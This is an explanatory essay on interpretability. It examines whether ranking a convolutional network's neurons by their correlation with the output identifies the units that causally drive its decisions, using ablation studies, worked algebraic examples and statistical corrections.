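# Does a neuron's correlation with the output identify the neurons that causally drive a convolutional network's decision?

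## What it means for a neuron to drive a decision

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that engineers fit to large collections of examples, most often images. It is most often used as a classifier, which takes in a picture and gives out a label such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". Thousands of small computing elements, called neurons, compute the label from the picture. Explaining how the network arrived at a label involves finding out which neurons mattered. One method that takes little computation is to run many pictures through the network and rank the neurons by how closely their activity rises and falls with the output. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (2017) proposed this correlation as an approximation to each neuron's influence on the output.

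A neuron's activation can correlate with the network's output because the neuron helps produce that output, or because both depend on the same feature of the image. Ranking neurons by correlation doesn't separate these two cases. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these networks work, and the statistical distinction between observing a quantity and setting it.

### From an image to a label

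*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The copy it examines sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A photograph enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, and slides each filter across the incoming grids. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Each filter therefore produces one new grid, called a channel or feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture and how strongly. The next layer takes these channels as its input. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos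 and Macke, 2018) has a diagram of a related network, VGG-M, in which the early filters pick up edges and the middle ones complex textures. Some of the middle filters match nothing that a person could name.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels. The fully connected layers follow, and each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Every logit appears in the denominator, so the probability of "bedroom" can fall merely because the logit for "youth hostel" rose.

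A unit here is one neuron of a fully connected layer or one whole channel of a convolutional layer. A channel counts as one unit because a single filter computes all of it with the same weights. A unit's activation is its value on a given image. For a channel, that value is a grid, which most methods first reduce to a single number; *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) gives the mean and the maximum over positions as examples.

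Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 in a VGG-16 network activates on airplanes, although none of the network's 365 scene labels is "airplane". They tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object that the network had not been trained on. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on the rest). This shows that the unit's activation correlates with airplanes, but not whether the network would label a photograph of an airfield differently if unit 150 were silent. Bau and colleagues raise the same question about a unit that activates on trees, saying that this may be a spurious correlation or that the unit may have a causal role.

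### Watching a unit and setting it

A is the activation of a unit, Y is an output such as the logit for "ski resort", and E is an average over a set of images. Two quantities need separate names.

The observational quantity is E[Y | A = a], the average output over images on which the unit happens to take the value a. To get it, one records the activation and output for each image, then sorts the images by activation. The Pearson correlation between A and Y summarizes in one number how this average changes with a.

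The interventional quantity is E[Y | do(A = a)], the average output over all the images when the unit's activation is set to a for every image. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an intervention on a neural network as replacing the function that computes a variable with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. Layers before the unit keep their values, and layers after it recompute theirs using the new activation. The unit's causal effect is the resulting change in the output.

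A variable can predict an outcome without causing it, as in an example from *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't change the risk of cancer. In symbols, P(cancer | stained) differs from P(cancer | not stained), while P(cancer | do(stained)) equals P(cancer | do(not stained)).

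The same thing happens in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose two units, A₁ and A₂, each take the value 1 on pictures with snow and 0 on the rest, and the ski-resort logit is Y = 3A₁, so A₂ has a weight of zero. Y is then 3 on snowy pictures and 0 on the others, so both units have an observed difference of 3 and correlate perfectly with the output. But overwriting A₂ with 0 on a snowy picture leaves Y at 3, while overwriting A₁ with 0 lowers Y to 0. The causal effect is therefore 3 for A₁ and 0 for A₂. Comparing snowy and snowless pictures could not reveal this difference, because the two units have the same value on every picture.

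Lansdell and Kording (2023), in *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, define both quantities for a single neuron that either fires (H = 1) or does not (H = 0), using a reward R that depends on the network's output. The observed dependence is E(R | H=1) − E(R | H=0), and the causal effect is E(R | do(H=1)) − E(R | do(H=0)). In their two-neuron example, the two quantities match if the neurons are independent of each other and differ if one neuron affects both the other neuron and the reward. Their simulated spiking neurons differ a good deal from the units of an image classifier, but the algebra and this condition apply to both.

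### The image as a common cause

That independence is hard to find in an image classifier. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) describes a feedforward network in Pearl's terms, where the input is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the system, and fixed, deterministic equations produce every activation from it. A unit's activation and the network's output are both functions of the image. Across a set of images, only the image varies independently, and its changes affect every unit and the output together.

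Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Part of the image's effect on the output may pass through the unit in question and the rest through other units, and the correlation does not separate the two. The common cause can also be a feature computed inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer in a language model whose activations predict that the model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, and the activations would predict refusal just as well. Similarly, an early snow detector in an image classifier could affect both a later unit and the logit. Using more images would estimate the correlation more precisely but would not remove the confounding.

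Epidemiologists must consider that a disease may have caused its supposed risk factor. The equivalent problem does not arise in a feedforward network, because computation goes only from image to label and the output cannot affect the unit.

The larger advantage of an artificial network is that experimenters don't have to infer a unit's causal effect from correlations. Neuroscientists usually do, because they record only a small subset of a brain's neurons, as *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* points out, and a correlation between two of those neurons may come from input that both share. Barrett and colleagues note that in an artificial network, the experimenter can record the activity of every unit on any image, read all the weights, and disturb a single unit exactly. Overwriting an activation takes a line or two of code and another run from that layer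 onward.

The same image can also go through twice, once with the unit untouched and once with it changed. A drug trial can never do that with a patient. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call the difference between the two runs the individual causal effect:

ICE = Y(image, with A set to a) − Y(image)

Their method deals with the network's inputs, but the definition applies equally well to a unit inside it. Averaging over images gives an average causal effect, which can differ greatly from the effect on a single image. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), one feature built from the internal activations of an image classifier had an expected causal effect of 0.097 on the output and an effect of 0.13 on a particular image. The gap can be much wider. If the output is a product, y = ab,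 raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100.

Joshi and colleagues are wary of claims about what would have happened on one particular input, because such claims need a model of what stays fixed. For one unit of a feedforward classifier, the network's own code is that model, so the answer for a given image is exact, although defining the question still involves some choices.

The experimenter has to choose what value to give the unit. It is usually zero (called ablation), but it can also be the unit's average or its activation on another image (activation patching). For a channel, the experimenter has to set every value in the grid, since many different grids share the same mean. Bleher objects to zero because it generally puts the network into a state that no image could have produced, in which case a changed output may be partly due to the strangeness of that state.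 The experimenter also has to choose the set of images. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a component with a clear effect on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another.

Whether a neuron drives a decision also depends on the size of its effect. Bleher remarks that intervening on single neurons reveals a link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the wiring diagram. Finding that a neuron has some effect somewhere therefore shows little more than that it is connected.

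Researchers commonly distinguish between observing a neuron's activation and intervening on it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses this distinction as one of three criteria for classifying methods that look inside neural networks. Cirillo and colleagues use observation to suggest hypotheses about which components matter and intervention to test them. In practice, researchers apply the distinction less strictly. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger causal claims than their methods supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings, which seems fair, since a word like "encodes" can mean many different things.

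### Three meanings of "drives the decision"

Even with the causal effect defined, "the decision" can still mean the label the network assigns to one image, its accuracy on one class, or its accuracy over all classes.

For a single image, an intervention changes the label only if it changes which logit is largest. Suppose "bedroom" leads "youth hostel" by 0.4. If removing a unit lowers the bedroom logit by 0.3 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the output changes but the label does not. If removing the unit lowers the bedroom logit by 0.5 instead, the label changes too. Studies that measure the logit and studies that measure the label can therefore reach different conclusions about the same unit and image.

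Accuracy compares the network's decision with the correct label. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one unit at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on the images of a single class (the class accuracy drop) and on the whole validation set (the overall accuracy drop). They trained an older network, AlexNet, on the same 365 scene types, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

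Removing a unit that serves only one or two classes hardly changes overall accuracy, because each class has only 200 of the validation set's 73,000 photographs. A 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels means 46 fewer photographs classified correctly, which lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 of a point. Even if removing a unit took one class from perfect accuracy to zero and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 of a point.

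Studies measure "class accuracy" differently, so their percentages are not always directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues count how many images of a class still receive the right label out of 365 possible labels. Bau and colleagues test how well the network separates one class from all the others, with the two sides balanced so that guessing scores 50%.

Both kinds of accuracy can also miss a unit's influence. If silencing a unit turns 30 right labels wrong and 30 wrong labels right, accuracy stays the same although 60 decisions have changed. A unit can therefore drive many decisions without improving the network's accuracy. Anyone who compares a correlation ranking with "importance" has to specify how importance is measured, because the choice affects the results. An earlier finding seemed to show that highly class-specific units were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues wrote partly to show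 that it was compatible with their own finding once overall accuracy was distinguished from class accuracy.

Which meaning matters depends on the task. Someone debugging a classifier usually starts from one wrong label or one weak class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention accidental regularities in training data as a source of such errors, and a unit that merely accompanies the error will mislead the search for its cause. Someone pruning a network, which means deleting units so that it fits on a small device, mostly watches overall accuracy, and by that measure deleting the bed unit appears to do almost no harm. A purely correlational ranking is riskier for editing, because changing units that have no causal effect leaves the picture the same. Bau and colleagues let users add doors to generated pictures or remove trees by switching units on and off, and Cirillo and colleagues describe work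 that rescales units linked to social bias in image generators.

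## How the correlation is computed and what it was first said to show

Benjamin Lengerich, Sandeep Konam and colleagues devised their correlation ranking to explain one prediction at a time. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* starts from four simpler scores from Konam's master's thesis: the sum and variance of a unit's activations on a photograph, and the sum and variance of its weights into the next layer. Lengerich and colleagues worried that scores based on a single photograph would be sensitive to noise, so they borrowed an idea from LIME, a method that explains a prediction by examining how a model behaves on similar inputs. They made many slightly altered copies of the photograph and looked for units that mattered across all of them.

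### Fifty noisy copies of one photograph

To make a copy, they multiply each pixel by a random number drawn from 1 + N(0, 0.1), a bell curve centred on 1. Black pixels stay black, and bright pixels change more than dark ones. The notation doesn't specify whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the standard deviation, a pixel of brightness 100 lands between about 80 and 120 in 95% of copies. If it is the variance, the range is about 38 to 162.

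They make 50 copies, run each one through the network, and record the activation aᵢ of every unit and the output oᵢ for copy i. With ā and ō as the averages over the copies, the activation–output correlation of a unit is

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(oᵢ − ō) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (oᵢ − ō)² ]

A unit's importance is the absolute value of its correlation with the output, |r|, so a negative correlation ranks as high as an equally strong positive one. The five units with the largest |r| in each layer count as important.

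The correlation is attractive because it takes few runs of the network to compute. Fifty runs give it for all 4,224 convolutional channels in VGG-16, whereas silencing the channels one at a time on a single photograph takes 4,224 runs.

Dividing by the two spreads removes information about how much the activation and the output vary. Activations of 2, 3 and 4 give r = 1 with outputs of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and also with outputs of 0.9990, 0.9992 and 0.9994. When a network is very confident about a photograph, its output barely changes across the copies, and the ranking then depends on how closely each unit tracks those tiny changes.

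A unit that hardly responds to the noise can also drop out of the ranking. Suppose the output is 10A + B, where A equals 1 on every copy and B varies around zero. B then has a correlation of 1 with the output, while A's correlation is undefined because A never varies. Yet setting A to zero would lower the output by 10.

### The evidence for "large influence"

Lengerich and colleagues tried the ranking on a VGG-16 network they had trained on the INRIA person dataset to detect whether a photograph contains a person. For each top unit, they used a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers in reverse, to find the patch of the photograph that had activated it. They used only layers 3 through 9, because patches from the first two layers were too small to train a classifier on and patches from layer 10 onward covered most of the picture. Five units in each of these seven layers gave 35 patches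 per photograph.

They compared the correlation with Konam's four scores and with a second new one, activation precision, which favours units whose activation stays nearly constant across the 50 copies. All the copies show the same scene, so a perfect network would give the same output for each, and the paper treats a steady activation as a sign that the unit has learned a feature that generalizes. The score is meant to be one divided by the variance, averaged over the positions in the channel. (The printed formula leaves out the factors of 1/n that would make it a variance, which matters to anyone who codes it from the page.)

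The researchers then checked the patches in two ways. They judged by eye, on five test photographs, what share of the patches contained some part of the person, a measure called patch localization. They also trained a second, much smaller convolutional network on the patches alone and measured its accuracy.

| Score used to pick units | Accuracy, top 5 | Accuracy, top 20 | Localization, top 5 | Localization, top 20 |
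|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation precision | 0.940 | 0.901 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Weight variance | 0.787 | 0.948 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Activation sum | 0.734 | 0.862 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Activation variance | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Activation–output correlation | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Weight sum | 0.607 | 0.703 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

With five patches per layer, correlation ranks fifth of six methods on accuracy, well behind activation precision. With twenty, it ranks second, behind the variance of the weights, which does not depend on the photograph. The methods barely differ on localization. The gap between 0.93 and 0.91 is three or four patches out of 175 (35 from each of five photographs). The comparison also does not include randomly chosen units, and a random patch from layer 8 or 9 would often include some of the person because it covers a large part of the picture.

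During training, the overlap between the units selected by correlation and those selected by precision grew as the network became more accurate. The researchers measured this overlap at each stage with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of five units that share three score 3/7, or 0.43.

The abstract states that the correlation identifies neurons that "exert large influence over the network output". The conclusion says only that the growing overlap suggests this. But the overlap could support a claim about influence only if activation precision were already known to measure influence, and it measures steadiness. The localization figures show that the chosen units respond to the part of the picture containing the person, and the second classifier shows that those patches contain information about people. Neither check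 involves changing a unit and observing the effect on the first network. The researchers set activations to zero only while tracing a unit back to its patch, a step in which the classifier's output plays no part.

The claim could still be true, and the top five units may well have had large effects on those photographs. Testing this would have taken only 35 extra runs per photograph, one for each selected unit, plus a similar number for randomly chosen units.

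### Rankings over a whole dataset

Noisy copies of one photograph all contain the same person in the same place, so correlations across them show which units fluctuate with the output when noise is added. Finding the units that distinguish people from lampposts requires different photographs.

Zhou and colleagues use the same Pearson formula over a set of different images. For unit i and class k, with xᵢ as the activation and pₖ as the probability that the network assigns to the class,

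corr(i, k) = E[(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)(pₖ − p̄ₖ)] / (σ(xᵢ) σ(pₖ))

where σ is the standard deviation over the images. Each unit gets one correlation per class, and the largest serves as its overall score.

Another common score leaves out the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience, where researchers had long used similar indices to describe what a cell responds to:

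selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. If a unit averages 3 on airplanes and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Because these units never have negative activations, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one class.

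Selectivity and correlation can differ greatly. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit's value is 1 on one in every hundred airplane photographs and 0 on all other images. Its selectivity is 1, the maximum, because it never responds to another class, but its correlation with the airplane label is only about 0.09 because its value is 0 on 99% of the airplanes.

Morcos and colleagues point out a different weakness: a unit that carries a little information about every class has a low selectivity index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. After sorting activations into bins a, its standard definition is

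I(A; C) = Σₐ Σ_c p(a, c) log₂[ p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) ]

where c runs over the classes and the answer comes out in bits. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active on exactly five of them and silent on the others provides 1 bit, and its selectivity is 0.38. A unit that is active on exactly one class provides only 0.47 bits, and its selectivity is 1. The two measures put these units in opposite orders.

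Morcos and colleagues found the same reversal in real networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the channels' class selectivity and raised their mutual information. Ablation is needed to test whether either measure predicts the damage from removing a unit.

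### Which output, and which number for a channel

Class selectivity compares a unit's activation with the correct label, while the correlation used by Zhou and colleagues compares it with the network's own probability for a class. These targets differ on photographs that the network misclassifies. For example, if a unit helps the network mistake bedrooms for youth hostels, its activation rises with the network's probability for "youth hostel" on photographs labelled "bedroom". The network's output is more relevant than the label for explaining its decisions, including its mistakes.

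The output must also be defined as either a probability or a logit. The probability flattens out near 0 and 1. With two classes, raising the lead of the winning logit from 0 to 3 takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.95, while raising the lead from 5 to 8 takes it from 0.993 to 0.9997. A correlation with the probability therefore mostly reflects images with intermediate probabilities. It also picks up units that affect another class's logit, since every probability depends on all the logits. *PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) uses the score before the softmax because the probability flattens out. Lengerich and colleagues refer only to the network's "overall output".

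Computing the correlation also requires reducing each channel's activations to a single number. Averaging over positions and summing over them give the same Pearson correlation if the grid size is fixed, because multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't change r. Taking the maximum generally gives a different correlation. For example, in a channel of 14 × 14 positions, a response of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere has a mean of about 0.05 and a maximum of 10, while a response of 0.2 everywhere has a mean and a maximum of 0.2. Averaging therefore suits textures that fill a picture, and the maximum suits small objects.

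Casacuberta and colleagues reject both on the ground that they discard the variety within the grid. Their method keeps every position as a separate variable, compresses these variables with principal component analysis, and then searches for transformations that make the combined variables correlate as strongly as possible with the class score:

Θ(Y) = α + Σⱼ φⱼ(Xⱼ) + ε

Y is the class score, the Xⱼ are the compressed activations, and the algorithm chooses the functions Θ and φⱼ. This can find nonlinear relationships that Pearson's formula would understate or miss. But searching over so many functions also makes it easier to find patterns in noise.

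Casacuberta and colleagues recommend using images of a single class, so that the ranking applies to that class. On 300 photographs of Egyptian cats, one of the highest-ranked channels in the first layer of a ResNet-18 network responded to whatever was next to the cat, and the channel that consistently picked out the cat ranked last. They take this as a sign that channels hold more information than the class object alone. Another possible explanation is that every photograph contains a cat, so a cat detector's activation may vary little between photographs, and a channel can only correlate with the output if its activation varies. The same channel might rank much higher if some of the photographs had no cat.

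The stated goal of *PCACE* is to find the neurons that "contribute the most to the final classification", which is a causal goal. The paper does not remove units one by one, because that would take too much computation, and it leaves both pruning and a comparison with other importance measures to future work.

### How much of a ranking is chance

Fifty copies is a small sample for a layer with hundreds of units. If a unit is unrelated to the output, and its activation and the output are both roughly normally distributed, then r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²) follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For n = 50, the standard deviation of r is 1/√49, or about 0.14, so most unrelated units will have correlations within 0.28 of zero.

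But the ranking keeps only the most extreme correlations. Layers 8 and 9 of VGG-16 have 512 channels each. An unrelated channel has a 1/512 chance of exceeding an |r| of about 0.43, so in a layer of 512 unrelated channels, one on average would exceed it by luck. About five would exceed 0.36, enough to fill the top five. The threshold would have to be about 0.52 to give a 95% chance that none of 512 independent, unrelated channels exceeds it.

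The one-in-512 value falls slowly as the number of images grows, to about 0.10 with 1,000 images and 0.03 with 10,000. Mutual information needs large samples even more, because its estimate is biased upward. With ten activation bins and ten classes, the usual approximation gives a bias of about 0.006 bits for 10,000 images, but more than one bit for 50 images, which makes the estimate worthless.

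The ranks of units with a real correlation are also uncertain. With 50 copies, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75, and a measured correlation of 0.5 has an interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.68. The fifth and tenth units in a layer could easily change places with a new batch of noise. The simplest way to check is to repeat the procedure with a new batch.

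Real units are also not independent, so chance correlations with the output tend to occur in groups. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the outputs among the images, which breaks any link between activations and outputs but preserves the links among units. The experimenter repeats the shuffle many times, each time recomputing every unit's correlation and recording the largest.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, ran a version of this check on a much longer list. They studied Walrus, a large transformer that predicts how fluids move, and used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activations into 22,528 learned features. They ranked the features by their Spearman correlation (Pearson's formula applied to ranks) with enstrophy, a measure of the swirling in a flow. Enstrophy is a physical quantity, not the model's output, but the statistical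 problem is the same.

The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, and the 99th percentile of the shuffled correlations was 0.30. About a tenth of all the features passed that threshold, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald concluded that enstrophy did little to distinguish between them. In a second ranking, the best feature reached 0.50, barely above the threshold of 0.48. Even these thresholds may be too low, because successive steps of a simulation resemble each other, and two slowly drifting series correlate by chance more often than shuffled ones do. Video frames would have the same problem, but copies with independent noise would not.

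Sampling error is the easier problem to fix. More images and a permutation test will deal with most of it, leaving a reliable correlation.

### Correlation rankings in 2026

Researchers still select units this way. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people ask in plain language which parts of a network are associated with which concept. The system ranks 224 filters in a CIFAR-10 classifier by an entropy-based class selectivity score, and 512 internal dimensions of a face-generating network by their Pearson correlation with attributes such as smiling. Chouman and colleagues use these scores to choose candidates, then amplify and silence the chosen filters in the classifier.

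Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, come much closer to the 2017 recipe. They study classifiers of crops, weeds and flowers that can sometimes name the right class from a small patch of background. The images are 20 × 20 pixel patches cut from the corners and centre of each photograph. They average each channel over its positions, discard the quarter of channels that vary least, and rank the rest by the absolute Pearson correlation between activation and the network's confidence in its prediction. From the top 100 in each layer, they study the 50 that vary most.

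They describe the purpose of this selection as finding "decision-relevant" activation behaviour. The filter is sometimes loose. In the middle VGG-16 layer they use, only 192 channels remain before the correlation step, so more than half of them pass. Confidence is also an odd target, because it belongs to whichever class the network scores highest on each patch. On the flower dataset, which has 102 classes, the networks classified 1.7% of patches correctly on average, so a channel that tracks confidence there is almost always tracking confidence in a wrong answer. The channel might still help to cause that answer, but the correlation cannot show whether it does.

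Dalal and colleagues mostly study which visual properties, such as edges and textures, go with high activation in the selected channels, and they test these associations statistically on held-out images. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the associations do not establish which features causally influence the classification, and they propose altering or removing those features as the next step.

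## Why a correlated neuron may have no effect

In the snow example, a unit with a weight of zero correlated perfectly with the ski-resort logit because it had the same value on every picture as a unit the logit depended on. Real units seldom match so exactly, so in practice we need to know how much of a unit's correlation comes from its own effect and how much from its resemblance to other units. When the output is a weighted sum of the units, we can separate the two with one line of algebra.

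Suppose the units of a layer have activations h₁, …, hₙ and the output is

o = Σⱼ wⱼ hⱼ

Overwriting hᵢ with a value that is higher by 1 changes o by wᵢ, because the other units in the layer keep their values. The weight wᵢ therefore gives the causal effect of unit i. The correlation starts from the covariance, which is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. Putting the sum in place of o gives

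Cov(hᵢ, o) = wᵢ Var(hᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The first term is the unit's own effect multiplied by its variance. The second is the sum of the other units' effects, each multiplied by that unit's covariance with unit i. Units in the same layer covary because the same image features drive them, so the second term is the source of confounding.

Dividing this covariance by the standard deviations of hᵢ and o gives the correlation. If the second term is zero for every unit, the correlation equals wᵢσ(hᵢ)/σ(o), and ranking units by its absolute value orders them by how far the output moves when each unit moves by one of its own standard deviations, which is a sensible measure of effect. The ranking stays roughly right while the second term is small compared with the first, but ordinary training doesn't keep it small.

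The formula is exact for a logit and the layer just before it. In ResNet-18, for example, each logit is a weighted sum of 512 channel averages plus a constant, and the constant has no effect on the covariance. For earlier layers the formula is an approximation, because there are nonlinear steps between those layers and the logit.

Even weak correlations among units can make the second term much larger than the first, because the second adds contributions from many units. In an example with 512 units, each has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The output gives 511 units a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 0. Each unit with a weight of 1 has a covariance of 52 with the output, of which 1 comes from the unit itself and 51 from the others. The unit with a weight of 0 has a covariance of 51.1, all from the others. Dividing by the standard deviations gives correlations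 of 0.319 and 0.313. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.03, so the unit with a weight of 0 could rank almost anywhere.

### Three outputs worked by hand

Three small examples show the kinds of error that can result. In each, units A, B and C have a variance of 1. A and B correlate at 0.9, and C is independent of both.

| Output | Unit | Change in output when the unit rises by 1 | Correlation with output |
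|---|---|---|---|
| o = A + 0.5C | A | +1 | 0.89 |
| | B | 0 | 0.80 |
| | C | +0.5 | 0.45 |
| o = A − 0.9B | A | +1 | 0.44 |
| | B | −0.9 | 0 |
| o = A − 0.5B | A | +1 | 0.93 |
| | B | −0.5 | 0.68 |

With o = A + 0.5C, B has a covariance of 0.9 with the output, entirely because B is correlated with A. The output's standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12, so B's correlation with the output is about 0.80. C affects the output, but its correlation is only 0.45. Selecting the two units with the highest correlations therefore keeps A and B and drops C.

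With o = A − 0.9B, B's own term is −0.9 and the term it gets through A is +0.9, so they cancel and B's correlation with the output is zero. A correlation ranking would put B last, yet raising B by 1 lowers the output by 0.9, about two of the output's standard deviations. Statisticians call a variable like B a suppressor, and an image classifier could well contain one. For example, if A responds to both white fur and snow, and B responds only to snow, then subtracting B leaves a cleaner signal for white fur.

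When o = A − 0.5B, B belongs in the ranking because it has a sizeable effect, but its correlation has the wrong sign. B correlates with the output at +0.68 because it usually rises with A, and A raises the output by more than B lowers it. Someone who silenced B to lower the score for a class would raise it instead. The 2017 method ranks neurons by the absolute value of r, which hides the wrong sign but doesn't correct it.

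### Why noisy pixels do not help

The noise in the 50 copies of a photograph randomizes the pixels, and every unit in the network receives the same altered pixels. A, B and the output therefore all move together, much as they do when the photograph changes. This differs from a randomized drug trial, in which chance decides who takes the drug and doesn't otherwise affect the patient.

For small noise, this can be written out. Let gᵢ be the list of slopes of unit i with respect to each pixel. The 2017 recipe multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so each slope needs multiplying by that pixel's brightness. If the factor has variance s², then

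Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) ≈ s² (gᵢ · gⱼ)

and the correlation between the two units is approximately the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and gⱼ. The same holds for a unit and the output. A correlation over noisy copies therefore measures how closely a unit's sensitivity to the pixels resembles the output's sensitivity to them. Two filters that detect slightly different snow textures would have similar slopes, and one of them could correlate strongly with the output even if no later layer used it.

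Using noisy copies of one image removes one source of confounding. Across varied photographs, a pillow unit may correlate with the "bedroom" logit simply because pillows and beds appear in the same rooms. Fifty noisy copies of one bedroom photograph all contain the same furniture, so differences in furniture can't produce the correlation. The remaining confounding comes from units that respond to the same pixels.

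A randomized experiment would add independent noise to each unit's activation. If ηᵢ is the noise added to unit i, then Cov(ηᵢ, o) = wᵢ Var(ηᵢ) in the linear case. There is no second term because the noise in one unit is independent of the noise in the others. But adding noise changes the activations, so this experiment is an intervention.

### Regression and partial correlation

There is also a purely statistical way to remove the second term. The experimenter has recorded every unit in the layer, so the covariances among the units are known, and the formula above becomes a set of n equations with n unknown weights. For o = A − 0.5B the covariances with the output are 0.55 and 0.40, and the equations are

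0.55 = w_A + 0.9 w_B

0.40 = 0.9 w_A + w_B

Their solution gives the true weights, w_A = 1 and w_B = −0.5. Ordinary linear regression of the output on all the units does the same calculation, which in matrix form is w = C⁻¹ Cov(h, o), where C is the covariance matrix of the units.

Partial correlation, a related measure, uses regression to remove from both the unit and the output whatever the other units can predict, and then correlates the remainders. In the first example, the partial correlation between B and the output is zero after controlling for A. Partial correlation is less informative about the size of an effect. If the output is an exact weighted sum, then after removing all the other units, the remainder of the output is wᵢ times the remainder of hᵢ. Every unit with a nonzero weight therefore has a partial correlation of +1 or −1, however small the weight.

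Both methods work only if the data include the relevant units. If A is missing in the first example, a regression on B and C gives B a weight of 0.9. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, derive a similar equation for the brain: the covariance between neurons and an animal's choice equals a constant times the neurons' covariance matrix times the weights. They note that standard regression could recover the weights from a recording of the whole population, but such a recording is generally unrealistic.

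In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, and regression does work for the last layer. But it is unnecessary there because anyone can read the weights from the file. A statistical correction would be useful in earlier layers, but regression has problems there.

Near-duplicate units make it hard to tell which one drives the output. If units A and B are equal on every image, then o = A, o = B and o = 0.5A + 0.5B fit the output o equally well, although overwriting B has a different effect in each. If A and B are almost equal, the data contain little information to separate their effects. The variance of an estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the unit's variance that the other units predict. With one other unit, this factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99.

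The number of images is another problem. Fifty copies can't determine weights for 512 channels, because infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the 50 outputs exactly. Ridge regression and the lasso address this by penalizing large weights, but the penalty then determines how weight is divided among near-duplicates. Ridge regression tends to split the weight between them, so an unused B would receive about half of A's weight. The lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and it may keep the wrong one. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar difficulty with brain recordings, where the number of covariances to estimate grows faster than the number of measurements. For 512 channels, that number is 131,328, counting each channel's variance.

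Nonlinear layers cause an error that more images do not remove. Suppose an image feature f is equally often 0, 1 or 2. Two units in the same layer respond to it, A = f and B = max(0, f − 1), so B is 0, 0 and 1. The later layers use only A and compute o = A², which gives 0, 1 and 4. A linear regression of o on A and B gives o = A + 2B, which fits perfectly. This equation predicts that raising B by 1 raises the output by 2, but overwriting B changes nothing. The partial correlation of B with the output, given A, is 1 because B accounts for the curve in the output that a linear function of A cannot fit.

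### Holding part of the image fixed

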